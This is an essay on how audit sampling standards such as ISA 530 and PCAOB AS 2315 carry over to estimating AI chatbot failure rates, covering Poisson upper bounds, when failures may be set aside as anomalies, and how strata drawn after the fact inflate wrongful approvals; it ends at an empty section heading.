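# When AI audit failures can be projected to a rate and when they can be set aside as anomalies

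## How audit samples become estimates, and the AI equivalents

Audit sampling means checking some of the items in a set of records and drawing a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors rely on it because a large company may record millions of sales and payments in a year, too many to check against their paperwork. People who test AI systems are in much the same position. A customer-service chatbot can hold a million conversations in a month. A tester reads a couple of thousand, finds a few that went wrong, and has to decide what to conclude about the rest.

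Auditors have written rules for that step. The main ones are in International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues and national regulators adopt with small changes. The current British version is *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator. The Irish version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), has the same numbered paragraphs. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow a separate standard, *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). All these standards were written for financial audits, not for language models. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists borrowing principles from finance and other audited sectors as future work, so any match between the two fields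 is still an analogy, and each term needs checking.

### What the auditor must do

Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor may accept some uncertainty from sampling when the time and expense of examining everything outweigh the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, the auditor must examine everything. Sampling helps most when the auditor has no special knowledge of which items are likely to be wrong.

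Under ISA 530, an auditor who samples must design the sample to fit the purpose of the test and the population, which is everything the conclusion is about (paragraph 6). The sample must be large enough (paragraph 7), and every sampling unit, the single item that the auditor draws and judges, must have a chance of selection (paragraph 8). The auditor must investigate the nature and cause of each error found (paragraph 12). An error is either a misstatement, which is a wrong amount in the accounts, or a deviation, which is the failure of a control, such as a manager's sign-off on payments, to operate as prescribed. The auditor must then project the misstatements, which means estimating the misstatements in the whole population from those in the sample (paragraph 14).

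An auditor can give every item "a chance of selection" by selecting haphazardly, which means picking items without any system while trying to avoid bias. But statistical sampling requires random selection with a known probability for each unit, and without these, the auditor can't quantify the uncertainty. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), which looked at seven large UK firms, found that several teams had recorded their selection as random when it was haphazard. An AI tester who scrolls through the logs and clicks on a reasonable-looking spread of conversations is also selecting haphazardly, and has no basis for a confidence bound.

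If an auditor looking for the causes of errors finds that many share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, the auditor may also test every other item in the population with that feature. Likewise, if three chatbot failures all occurred in Turkish, a tester would check the other Turkish conversations.

### Projecting amounts, and why a rate needs no projection

Auditors project misstatements using simple arithmetic. All the firms in the FRC review required either the ratio method or the difference method, except when auditors used a specialised technique that samples individual units of money. Under the ratio method, the auditor calculates what share of the sampled money was wrong and applies that share to the total. Under the difference method, the auditor multiplies the average error per sampled item by the number of items in the population.

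An example in the PCAOB standard uses what amounts to the difference method. An auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, or 50 items, and finds overstatements of $3,000. That is $60 per item, so the projected overstatement for the population is $60,000. The ratio method also requires the recorded values. If the 50 items add up to $100,000 and the whole population to $1.6 million, the overstatement is 3% of the sampled value, and 3% of $1.6 million is $48,000. The two answers differ because the sampled items were larger than average. The ratio method suits errors that grow with the size of the item, while the difference method suits errors that are about the same size for every item.

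A deviation has no amount, because the manager either signed or didn't. Paragraph A20 of ISA 530 therefore does not require explicit projection of deviations, since the deviation rate in the sample is also the projected rate for the population. Dividing the number of deviations by the sample size already projects them to the population.

In most AI failure counts, every failure counts as one. A judge, the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure, marks a response as harmful or harmless, or an agent's run as honest or cheating. The ratio and difference methods then give the same answer, and neither adds anything to the failure rate. They would give different answers for an agent that pays out refunds, because each mistake has a dollar amount.

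Because AI failures resemble deviations, their rate does not measure how often damage occurs. The PCAOB standard notes that a payment with no evidence of approval may still be a proper payment, so deviations at a given rate ordinarily lead to misstatements at a lower rate. Similarly, a chatbot that gives out forbidden instructions has failed, but many of the people who receive them may do nothing with them.

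### Three failures in 2,000 conversations

Suppose a chatbot held 1,000,000 conversations last month. Testers draw 2,000 of them at random, a judge reads each one, and 3 fail. The estimated failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which projects to 1,500 failed conversations for the month, but the testers have identified only three of them. ISA 530 (paragraph A18) acknowledges the equivalent problem in accounts, where a projection gives a broad view of the scale of misstatement but may not be enough to determine what amount to record.

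Another sample of 2,000 might have contained one failure, or six. Auditors call this sampling risk, the risk that a conclusion from the sample differs from the one they would have reached by applying the same procedure to the entire population. If the sample overstates the failure rate, the auditor usually does extra work, which tends to expose the mistake. A sample that understates the rate is worse, because the auditor can stop there and trust a control that does not work. The upper confidence bound, which the true rate is unlikely to exceed given the sample, is therefore often the number to look at.

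For rare failures the bound comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event occurs when it has many chances to happen and is unlikely at each. Write λ for the number of failures that samples of this size would contain on average. The tester looks for the λ at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would come up only 5% of the time. With no failures that means solving e^(−λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = 3.0. With three failures, the probabilities of finding 0, 1, 2 and 3 have to add up to 5%:

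e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.05

The solution is λ = 7.75. Dividing this by the sample size of 2,000 gives a rate of about 0.39%, or about 3,880 failed conversations in the month.

| Failures in 2,000 | Estimate per million | Poisson factor (95%) | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 500 | 4.75 | about 2,380 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3,150 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 7.75 | about 3,880 |

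Even a clean sample leaves room for 1,500 failures in the million.

The choice of 95% is a convention. Firms in the FRC review generally used confidence levels of 90 to 95% for the balances that worried them most and 33 to 50% where risk was low. The review also says auditors interpret a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated, which slightly overstates what the calculation shows. The 95% means that if a tester drew many such samples and computed an upper bound from each, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

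The tester then compares the bound with the tolerable rate, the highest error rate the auditor will accept, which is set before testing. Under the PCAOB standard, a tolerable rate of 5% or less is reasonable when the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and on this one test of it, and 10% or more when less depends on the sample. For the chatbot, 5% would mean 50,000 failed conversations a month, which would be hard to defend if the failures were dangerous. If the testers set the tolerable rate at 0.5%, the sample supports the chatbot, because the bound of 0.39% is below that rate. If they set it at 0.2%, the sample does not support the chatbot, because the bound is above that rate even though the estimate of 0.15% is below it.

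Lower tolerable rates require larger samples. If a tester expects no failures, the sample needed is 3.0 divided by the tolerable rate, which is 60 items for 5%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. Accounting firms work at the small end of this scale. For a control that operates many times a day, the FRC found that firms used samples of between 10 and 60 when they planned for no deviations, and two firms let their teams plan for one deviation if they raised the sample from 25 to 40.

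Once a population is large, its size has a negligible effect on sample size, according to an appendix to the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530 (October 2009)* (2009). A sample of 2,000 with three failures would give the same 0.39% bound for a service with 100 million conversations, where that bound would correspond to about 388,000 failures.

### What the terms become in an AI test

A sample supports conclusions only about the set it came from. The PCAOB standard gives the example of an auditor who samples recorded items to look for omitted ones, and can't find them because they aren't in the records. If the chatbot's logs leave out conversations that users deleted, the 0.15% applies only to logged conversations. Likewise, a random sample from a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, gives a failure rate only for that benchmark.

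The same model can have different failure rates depending on the sampling unit. If the 2,000 conversations contain 20,000 responses, and each failed conversation contains one bad response, 0.15% of conversations failed but only 0.015% of responses did. The tester also can't treat the responses as a random sample of 20,000 independent ones, because responses in the same conversation may well fail together.

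An unsigned invoice stays unsigned however often the auditor looks at it, but a language model usually picks its words partly by chance. The same prompt can pass once and fail the next time, so it has a probability of failing rather than a fixed result. A prompt that fails in 1 run out of 100 will most likely pass a single test, yet it will produce about 100 failures if users send it 10,000 times. The sampling unit therefore has to be the single run, which is one prompt with the response it got on that occasion. Logged conversations already meet this requirement because they record responses that were actually given. When testers run prompts afresh, a failure that does not reproduce still counts, because the rerun is a separate unit.

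Auditors have had less reason to worry about this, since they generally expect a computerised control to do the same thing every time, and they sample such controls less often than manual ones. That expectation is now under discussion in auditing too. In August 2026 the IAASB published drafts of three related standards, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), with comments due by December 15. The consultation paper from the AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), reproduces a question on whether readers support new guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls.

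The AI judge decides whether each sampled conversation is a failure, as an auditor decides whether an item is wrong. Its mistakes belong to non-sampling risk, the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. ISA 530 gives as examples an unsuitable procedure, misread evidence and a failure to recognise an error. When failures are rare, even a fairly good judge can spoil the estimate. If it wrongly flags 1 sound conversation in 1,000, it will produce about two false failures in a sample of 2,000, so most of the three failures found might be the judge's own mistakes. If it flags nothing wrongly but misses half of the real failures, the best guess for the month is 3,000 failures, not 1,500. The Poisson bound covers neither case. Having a model read all million conversations would remove the sampling risk but leave the judge's errors in place. The PCAOB standard treats non-sampling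 risk as reducible to a negligible level through planning and supervision. That looks optimistic for an AI judge looking for failures that occur at a rate of 1.5 per 1,000, unless someone has measured its false alarms and misses.

ISA 530 also covers sampled items that cannot be judged. If the procedure does not apply to an item, as with a properly voided cheque, the auditor draws a replacement. If the auditor cannot carry out the procedure or a suitable alternative, for example because the documents are lost, the item counts as an error (paragraphs 10 and 11). By analogy, an AI auditor would replace a conversation in which the user typed nothing, but would count a corrupted log as a failure. Counting it this way is harsh, but it means that nobody gains by losing records. Five corrupted logs among the 2,000 would raise the count from 3 to 8 and the estimate to 0.4%.

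These estimates hold only if the three failures came from the random sample and all three stay in the count. With one removed, the estimate falls from 1,500 to 1,000 and the bound from about 3,880 to 3,150. Audit practice has two exceptions to the rule that errors go into the projection. The first is an anomaly, which the auditor may leave out after showing, with a high degree of certainty, that the error is not representative of errors in the population. The second is targeted selection, in which testers choose or search for items because they seem likely to fail, so there is no random sample to project from. Targeted selection is common in AI work. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that AI audits often cover only 10 to 50 cases and that testers decide what to try next as they go.

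## The argument for projecting every failure in a random sample

The strictest view is that auditors should project every failure in a random sample, however odd it looks. The PCAOB standard comes close to this view because its text has no exception for anomalies. Under it, auditors consider an error's cause in addition to projecting the error, so a good explanation does not remove the error from the count. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms. All six generally required projection, and one prohibited its auditors from treating any misstatement as an anomaly.

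### The red cube

The main argument for this view comes from *Sample error characteristics and projection of error to audit populations* (Burgstahler and Jiambalvo, 1986), which compares an account to an urn in which black balls are sound items and red balls are items with errors. The auditor draws some of the balls, putting each one back, and estimates how many red ones the urn holds. If one of the red items drawn is a cube, the auditor is tempted to call it a one-off because nothing else in the sample looks like it.

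Suppose the urn holds 10,000 items and the auditor draws 100, getting 97 black balls, 2 red balls and the cube. If the auditor projects all three red items, the estimate is

10,000 × 3/100 = 300 red items.

If the auditor isolates the cube, it counts once, and only the two red balls go into the projection, from the other 99 draws to the other 9,999 items:

1 + 9,999 × 2/99 = 203 red items.

The lower figure assumes that the urn holds no other oddly shaped red items, such as a second cube, a cone or a disc, and the sample can't support that assumption. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo thought auditors could seldom rule out their equivalents in real accounts, because every error has something unique about it.

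A sample of 100 from 10,000 items has about a 1% chance of including any particular item. So if the cube is the only odd red item in the urn, 99 samples in 100 would have missed it. If the urn instead holds 100 odd red items, each with a different shape, the chance of drawing at least one is about 63%. If it also holds 200 red balls, the true total is 300 red items, but an auditor who isolates every odd shape will typically estimate about 203.

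Projecting every failure gives an estimate that is far too high in some samples but correct on average. Suppose the urn holds 200 red balls and one red cube. A sample that includes the cube will give an estimate of about 300 red items, when the true number is 201. About 99 samples in 100 miss the cube, and their estimates average 200, which is one too low. Over many samples, the estimates average 201, so statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers replied in *Projecting sample misstatements to audit populations* (1997) that a biased estimate, which leaves out errors known not to recur, can be more precise under some conditions.

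Burgstahler and Jiambalvo also had a more basic objection to isolation. All sampling, statistical or not, assumes that the items the auditor has seen are evidence about the items the auditor hasn't. An auditor who treats 97 black balls as evidence about the rest of the urn, but refuses to treat the cube as evidence, applies that assumption only when it helps the account.

The urn example also shows a gap in the anomaly exception. The AUASB's Australian text, which matches ISA 530, limits the exception to "extremely rare circumstances" and requires evidence that the error does not affect the rest of the population. A thorough auditor might well prove that the urn contains no second cube, which would satisfy the wording even though the cones and discs would still be in the urn.

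### Failures of kinds not yet seen

Projecting one cube to 100 red items doesn't require 99 more cubes in the urn. The Good-Turing estimator, a standard result in statistics, gives the same figure by estimating how many items are of kinds not yet drawn. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how much of a forest's wildlife they have yet to find. To estimate the chance that the next draw will be of a new kind, they divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. In the urn, the cube is the only kind seen exactly once in 100 draws, so the chance is 1%, or about 100 items of shapes not yet drawn. If all the sound items are black balls, those 100 items are red, and together with the 200 red balls they make 300.

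Böhme tried the estimator on a fuzzer, a program that tests other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The "kinds" were the different paths an input could take through an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had been taken by only one input each, so the estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After a day it was below 1 in a million. These estimates matched the actual rate of discovery well, even though the fuzzer's later inputs depend on its earlier results. Lee and Böhme (2024) proved in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that, for independent draws, the expected share of unseen kinds depends almost entirely on how many kinds appear once, twice and so on in the sample. This result is about averages, and an estimate based on a single cube is still very rough.

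Whoever sorts the failures decides what counts as a kind. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a related method from ecology to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed. To decide when two fragments were the same, they matched them by the words they shared. A stricter test would have made more fragments look unique.

The same goes for the three failed conversations in the sample of 2,000. One tester might file all three under "wrong refund advice" and another might see three unrelated incidents, but the overall rate is the same. If the three are of one kind, an estimated 0.15% of conversations fail in that way. If each is unique, the Good-Turing estimate is that 0.15% of conversations fail in ways nobody has seen yet. Either way, the projection is 1,500 failures in the month, whereas a tester who isolates all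 three as unique would report 3.

### A second chance for a bad account

Auditors have to approve or refuse an account as well as estimate its errors. *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts* (Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues, 2004) reports how isolating errors affects that decision, as worked out at a mathematics workshop in Delft in March 2004. Staff of the Netherlands Court of Audit had brought the problem to the workshop because the court had a long-standing dispute with the audit departments of several ministries over whether isolating errors was acceptable.

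Hendriks and colleagues begin with an account of €1 million. The auditor samples 100 individual euros, each standing for €10,000, and checks the item that each belongs to. The auditor will accept at most €40,000 of error, or 4%. The auditor finds one error, in a personnel item. The Poisson factor for one error is 4.75, so the upper bound on the total error is €47,500. This exceeds the limit, so the auditor must refuse approval.

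The auditor then notices that this error could only have happened in a personnel item. Personnel items make up €200,000 of the total and materials the other €800,000. None of the 80 euros sampled from materials had an error, so the bound for materials is 3.0 × €10,000, or €30,000. The auditor checks every personnel item and finds no further errors, which leaves a known error of €5,000. The new total is €35,000, and the auditor approves the account.

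Even when the auditor counts every error correctly, isolation gives an account a second chance to pass. Without isolation, an account with too much error passes only if the sample happens to contain no errors, and the auditor chooses a sample size that keeps the chance of this to at most 5%. With isolation, the account can also pass when the sample does contain errors, as long as the auditor can assign them to strata and bring the recalculated bound below the limit. These additional approvals mean that the total chance of passing such an account can exceed 5%. The recalculated bound is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditor created the "clean" part of the account by removing the parts where errors turned up.

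How much harm this does depends on the strata. It does the least when there are only two, the auditor defines them before drawing the sample and samples both at the same rate, and the errors can be measured but not corrected. In that case, with a limit of 4%, the smallest sample that can lead to approval is 75. At that size, the bound for a clean stratum takes up the whole €40,000 and leaves no room for known errors in the other stratum, so isolating the errors can't get the account approved. Hendriks and colleagues showed that the risk of wrongful approval stays within 5% for samples up to twice the minimum, or 150.

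The sample of 100 in their own example falls inside that range. The approval at €35,000 would have been within the rules of the test if the auditor had separated personnel from materials before sampling, but not if the auditor thought of the split only after seeing the error.

### More strata, more wrongful approvals

The risk grows quickly with the number of strata, even when the auditor defines the strata in advance. Hendriks and colleagues took an account with a true error of 5%, which the auditor should reject, and a sample of about 120, which is large enough to tolerate one error. They divided the account into equal strata with equal error rates. Again the auditor could not correct the errors, but examined every item in any stratum where a sampled item was wrong.

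| Strata | Sample size | Chance of wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 119 | 0.115 |
| 12 | 120 | 0.223 |
| 14 | 126 | 0.363 |
| 17 | 119 | 0.591 |
| 19 | 133 | 0.468 |

The figures don't change smoothly because strata and sampled items come in whole numbers. With 17 strata, the bound for the clean strata takes up about 2.5% of the account's value, which leaves 1.5% for known errors. Each stratum contains errors worth only about 0.3% of the account, so the auditor can find errors in five different strata, examine all five in full, and still approve. Without isolation, the auditor would approve on the same sample only if it contained no more than one error, which would happen less than 2% of the time.

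An auditor who draws the strata after finding the errors has even more freedom, since with a little creativity they can find a small stratum to fit every error. Hendriks and colleagues modelled the extreme case, in which the auditor thinks each error is so unusual that no others like it could exist. They divided the €1 million into 1,000 strata of €1,000 and sampled 100 euros. Approval was close to certain for true error rates up to 11%, and its probability fell below 5% only above 24.4%.

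If the true error rate is 10%, a typical sample of 100 euros contains ten errors. The auditor examines those ten strata, finds about €1,000 of error in total, and treats the other 90 sampled euros as a clean sample from the remaining €990,000. That gives a bound of €33,000, or €34,000 after adding the €1,000 already found, so the auditor approves an account that contains €100,000 of error. The ordinary bound for ten errors would have been about €170,000.

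Correcting the errors helps because it removes some of them from the account. To test this, Hendriks and colleagues set the true error just high enough that the account would still reach the 4% limit after the auditor corrected one whole stratum. With samples of about 100, the chance of wrongful approval was between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the number of strata. With the minimum sample of 75, it rose to between 0.11 and 0.18 for three or more strata. A corrected stratum adds nothing to the total, so the account can pass even when a minimum-size sample contains errors. A smaller sample is also more likely to miss the errors in the other strata.

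A developer who patches the cause of a chatbot failure and then deletes that failure from the count is doing much the same thing. The patch may well have lowered the true failure rate, but the developer can't tell by how much from the old sample. Finding out would require reading another 2,000 conversations, randomly sampled from the patched model.

None of this shows how often auditors go wrong in practice. Hendriks and colleagues were looking for set-ups in which the risk went well above 5%, and they admit that equal error rates across strata appear to be the worst case. They also had only a week, and left open whether their models reflected common practice. I would be wary of quoting the 0.59 figure without mentioning the 17 strata. Hendriks and colleagues still concluded that the rules on isolation and correction in ISA 530, as it stood then, needed to be reconsidered.

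### Any conversation can look unique

Their calculations carry over to AI tests fairly directly because they assumed that every euro is either entirely right or entirely wrong. That assumption is crude for accounts, but a pass-or-fail judge treats conversations the same way.

The temptation to treat a failure as isolated is probably stronger in AI testing, though. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo suspected that the details of a case make an error seem unique (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, 1994, *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency*). A ledger entry has a handful of details, such as a date, an amount and a supplier, while a chatbot log has the language, the time of day, the model version, the user's spelling mistakes, any attached files and every word the user typed. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 combinations, more than one for each of the million conversations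 in the month. Even a tester acting in good faith who looks for something unusual about a failed conversation will nearly always find it.

With three failures in the sample, the chatbot did not pass at a tolerable rate of 0.2%, or 2,000 failures in the month. Suppose the testers decide that all three were one-offs. They treat the other 1,997 conversations as a sample with no failures, which gives an upper bound of about 1,502 failures in the month, and add the three known failures to get 1,505. This is below 2,000, so the chatbot passes. Under this rule, it would keep passing until the sample contained about 268 failures, more than 13% of the conversations.

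Larger strata can also make the projection too low. Suppose the sample took one conversation in every 500, and one of the failures happened in Turkish, with a spreadsheet attached. The month had only 40 such conversations. If the testers project that failure to the whole population, it counts as 500 failures, but if they project it only to its own stratum, it can count as 40 at most. A sample of one in 500 would usually have missed a group of 40. This group is in the analysis only because the testers defined it around a failure they had already found.

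Strata that the testers choose beforehand don't shrink the estimate in this way. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor may divide the items into groups when planning the sample, and then projects each group separately and adds up the results. Suppose the testers had planned to sample 1,600 of the 800,000 English conversations and 400 of the 200,000 in other languages. If all three failures were in other languages, the projection would be 3/400 of 200,000, or 1,500, the same as before.

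They could then read all 200,000 of those conversations and replace the estimate with a count. Their sample of 2,000 is between 1,500, the minimum for a 0.2% limit, and twice that minimum, so two fixed strata keep the risk within 5%. The clean English sample puts an upper bound of 1,500 on failures in English, so the chatbot would pass only if the full reading found no more than 500 in the other languages. The sample suggests it would find about 1,500.

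## The argument for setting aside failures with a contained cause

Projecting every failure is hardest to defend when the testers know exactly what went wrong and which conversations it affected. Suppose one of the three failures in the sample of 2,000 happened during an hour-long outage, when the chatbot could not reach the order database and told some customers that their orders didn't exist. According to server logs, 4,000 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations took place in that hour. The sample included eight of them, one of which failed.

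The testers read all 4,000 and find 400 failures, so for that hour they have a count and no longer need an estimate. The other 1,992 sampled conversations contain 2 failures and stand for the remaining 996,000. The total for the month is

996,000 × 2/1,992 + 400 = 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 failures.

| Treatment of the outage failure | Estimate for the month | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Project it with the other two | 1,500 | about 3,880 |
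| Examine the whole outage and add the 400 | 1,400 | 3,550 |
| Drop it, counting it once | 1,001 | 3,151 |

The sample took one conversation in every 500, so projection counts the outage failure as 500 failures, when the true number was 400. Dropping it from the projection counts it as 1. The bound of 3,550 is the usual bound for two failures, 6.3 × 500 = 3,150, plus the known 400.

Reading every conversation from the outage could also have raised the estimate. If 900 of the 4,000 conversations had failed, the total would have been 1,900, above the 1,500 from projection. Dropping a failure always lowers the estimate, but testers who commit to reading every conversation the cause affected don't know in advance whether the estimate will rise or fall.

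### What the auditor has to prove

Under paragraph 13 of ISA 530, an auditor presumes that a sampled error is not an anomaly, since anomalies arise only in "extremely rare circumstances". To treat the error as an anomaly, the auditor needs a high degree of certainty that it is not representative of the population. The auditor must get that certainty from additional procedures that produce evidence that the error does not affect the rest of the population. The auditor therefore has to look outside the place where the error turned up.

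In the chatbot example, the testers can read the 4,000 conversations to learn how much damage the outage did, but they can't learn about the other 996,000 this way. For those, they would need to show that the database stayed reachable for the rest of the month. They would also need to show that the sampled conversation failed because of the outage and would not have failed on another day.

The sample alone can't establish that the failures were confined to the outage. None of the other 1,992 conversations failed through a lost database connection, but that result is consistent with up to 3.0 × 500 = 1,500 such failures elsewhere in the month. Ruling them out requires understanding the cause and having records that cover every conversation, such as connection logs. An outage is an easy case because it usually leaves such records.

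Once the auditor has established an anomaly, paragraph A19 allows its exclusion from the projection. The auditor must still consider its effect, unless the company has corrected it. Under paragraph A22, the best estimate of misstatement is the projected amount plus the anomalous amount, and the auditor compares that sum with the tolerable misstatement. Suppose the chatbot's tolerable rate were 0.12%, or 1,200 failures. Testers who dropped the outage failure would put the total at 1,001, under the limit, while testers who added the 400 would put it at 1,400, over the limit. (Both upper bounds are far above 1,200, so a tester who used the bound would not pass the chatbot either way.)

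The wording of A19 in IAASA's text leaves some doubt about how much to add. It refers to the effect of "any such misstatement", which a tester could take to mean only the single sampled failure, giving 1,001. But the testers have now found the other 399 failures, and if they left those out, they would report fewer failures than they know about. The PCAOB standard is clearer, because it requires the auditor to add the misstatements found in any items examined in full to the projection from the sample.

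Paragraph 13 covers both deviations and misstatements, but A19 and A22 deal only with misstatements, and A20 simply equates the deviation rate in the sample with the rate in the population. An auditor can therefore classify a missing signature as an anomaly and find no instruction on how to recalculate the rate. This gap matters more for AI than for accounts because AI failures resemble deviations, so the figure of 1,400 comes from applying the rule for misstatements to them. I see no harm in this when the testers have counted every failure in the outage.

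### Errors that share a feature

Paragraph A17 lets the auditor test every item that shares a feature with the errors found. This step is optional, and it does not allow the auditor to leave anything out of the projection. It is easy to confuse with the anomaly rule because either can lead the auditor to examine a whole group.

Suppose again that the three failures all occurred in Turkish, and that the testers read every Turkish conversation in the month. They learn how many failed, and perhaps why, but not whether the fault is confined to Turkish. It might lie in how the chatbot reads dates, in which case German and Polish conversations would fail too. To treat the failures as contained, the testers would have to rule out the same fault in other languages, just as paragraph 13 requires evidence about the rest of the population.

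Under A17, the auditor also has to consider that errors with a common feature may be intentional and may indicate fraud.

### How the exception became "extremely rare"

Older versions of the rule made anomalies sound more ordinary. The Australian Accounting Research Foundation's *Audit Sampling and Other Selective Testing Procedures* (1998), which was consistent in all material respects with the ISA 530 of its day, defined an "anomalous error" as one that arises from an isolated event and has not recurred "other than on specifically identifiable occasions". The auditor needed a high degree of certainty then too, but the guidance on these errors began with the word "sometimes".

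That guidance also gave two examples. In one, a computer breakdown caused an error, and the auditor knew that the breakdown had happened on only one day of the period. The auditor could measure its effect by examining that day's transactions, much as the chatbot's testers read the conversations from the outage. In the other, one branch used the wrong formula to value all its inventory. To establish that this error was an anomaly, the auditor had to check that the other branches had used the right formula.

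In both examples the auditor isolates a cause that has known limits but may have produced hundreds of errors. The red cube from the urn would not meet this definition. It looks unlike the other red items, but the auditor knows of no event that put it there.

National versions of the standard differed slightly. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling and Other Means of Testing* (2006) kept both examples but left out the "high degree of certainty", requiring only sufficient appropriate evidence. It also said auditors needed to exclude an established anomaly from the projection, whereas the 1998 text had only allowed them to. The international standard kept the stronger phrase, and AUASB's *Proposed Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling (Revised and Redrafted)* (2008) restored it in Australia.

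The present wording comes from a redraft that turned the guidance on anomalies into a requirement. The IAASB put the redraft out for comment in July 2007 and approved it in June 2008. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), written by the board's staff, explains the decision. One of the 44 respondents thought the requirement unnecessary because another standard already covered anomalous misstatements implicitly. The board disagreed, fearing that without explicit duties auditors would wrongly dismiss errors as anomalies. Other respondents found "extremely rare circumstances" and "high degree of certainty" excessive. The board kept both phrases, reasoning that an anomaly by definition results from a non-recurring event or set of circumstances and so should be extremely rare.

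That reasoning fits the 1998 definition better than the one the board had just approved. An anomaly is now an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population, and the definition no longer mentions an event or a cause. The guidance no longer mentions the breakdown or the branch formula either. The burden of proof is heavier than it was, but the current text gives auditors less help in working out what they have to prove. An auditor who reads only that text could easily start by asking whether the error looks unusual.

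The board also deleted from its draft a warning that the smaller the sample in which an error occurs, the harder it is to be certain that the error is an anomaly. The board worried that auditors would take this to mean that a large sample makes an error easier to explain away. But the warning was true. If the chatbot's testers had read 10,000 conversations instead of 2,000 and found no second failure of the outage type, the number of such failures that could remain elsewhere would have fallen from as many as 1,500 to about 300. With 300 still possible, the testers could hardly have had a high degree of certainty that the failure was an anomaly.

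The redraft made isolation harder to justify, but it set no rule on whether the auditor must define the affected group before or after seeing the errors. Hendriks and colleagues had treated this timing as crucial.

Paragraph 13 has the same wording in the FRC's October 2009 text and the Irish October 2022 text. The IAASB's August 2026 drafts on audit evidence could affect what counts as adequate proof of an anomaly, even if paragraph 13 doesn't change.

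### The American standards

The PCAOB standard does not explain why it has no anomaly clause. Its age may be part of the reason, since it took effect in June 1983, fifteen years before the Australian text with the computer breakdown. An amendment due on December 15, 2026 changes only paragraph .11, on non-sampling risk.

An auditor working under the PCAOB standard could still arrive at 1,400 by planning to treat the outage separately. When designing a test, the auditor may choose to examine certain items in full and sample only from the rest. If the chatbot's testers knew about the outage before they drew the sample, they could read all of the 4,000 conversations and sample from the other 996,000. The standard has no provision for removing a failure from the sample after the auditor has found it.

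The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for most other American audits, including those of private companies. Its sampling standard, AU-C 530, developed from its *Proposed Statement on Auditing Standards, Audit Sampling (Redrafted)* (2009). According to a summary on a personal blog, *Statement on Auditing Standards, Audit Sampling (Redrafted)* (2011), the AICPA's board used ISA 530 as its base and removed differences from it for which the board saw no compelling reason. On that policy alone, one would expect AU-C 530 to include ISA 530's anomaly clause.

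But the Journal of Accountancy (2009) reported the board's view that its proposal did not significantly change the existing American standard, and the guide O'Reilly's *AU 350* describes the final version similarly. The PCAOB standard is based on the same American text. Allowing auditors to leave sampled errors out of a projection would have been a significant change, so AU-C 530 probably lacks the exception too. If so, the board must have had what it considered a compelling reason to omit it.

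### When a biased estimate is the closer one

The main theoretical defence of isolation is the reply that Wheeler and colleagues made to Burgstahler and Jiambalvo. They objected that a focus on bias ignores how widely estimates scatter from one sample to the next. The mean squared error takes account of both:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The variance measures the scatter, and the square root of the whole gives the size of a typical miss.

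An auditor again draws a sample of 100 from the urn with 200 red balls and one red cube. If the auditor projects every red item in the sample, the estimate is right on average, with a typical miss of 140.3 items. If the auditor leaves out the cube whenever it turns up, the estimate is one item too low on average, but the typical miss falls to 140.0. The biased estimate does slightly better because it avoids the rare sample in which the cube adds 100 to the estimate.

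The same arithmetic shows when omission stops paying. Write p for the share of ordinary errors in the population, q for the share of odd ones, and n for the sample size. The mean squared errors, as shares of the population, are

project everything: (p + q)(1 − p − q)/n

leave out the odd ones: p(1 − p)/n + q²

The second is smaller when (n + 1) × q < 1 − 2p. If errors are rare, the right-hand side is close to 1, so leaving out the odd errors gives the more precise estimate when a sample would contain fewer than about one of them on average.

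| Odd red items in the urn, besides 200 red balls | Typical miss, projecting everything | Typical miss, leaving out odd items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140.3 | 140.0 |
| 50 | 156 | 149 |
| 100 | 171 | 172 |

In this urn, omission typically misses by less when there are fewer than about 95 odd items, and projection does when there are more, but the advantage is never large. It can be larger where ordinary errors are rarer. For example, with 50 odd items and no red balls, the typical miss is about 71 for projection and 50 for omission.

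Wheeler and colleagues used simulation to find where the biased estimate does better, and the answer likewise depended on the sample size and the frequency of errors. In *Projecting sample misstatements to audit populations*, they concluded that isolation is appropriate under specific conditions. They were considering errors "known not to recur", and I think the main difficulty is establishing that an error won't recur. An auditor who finds one unusual error can't tell from the sample whether the population holds one or a hundred, and the choice of method depends on which it is. Evidence about the cause might settle that, so the statistical defence of isolation depends on the same proof of containment that paragraph 13 requires.

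### Precision does not control wrongful approval

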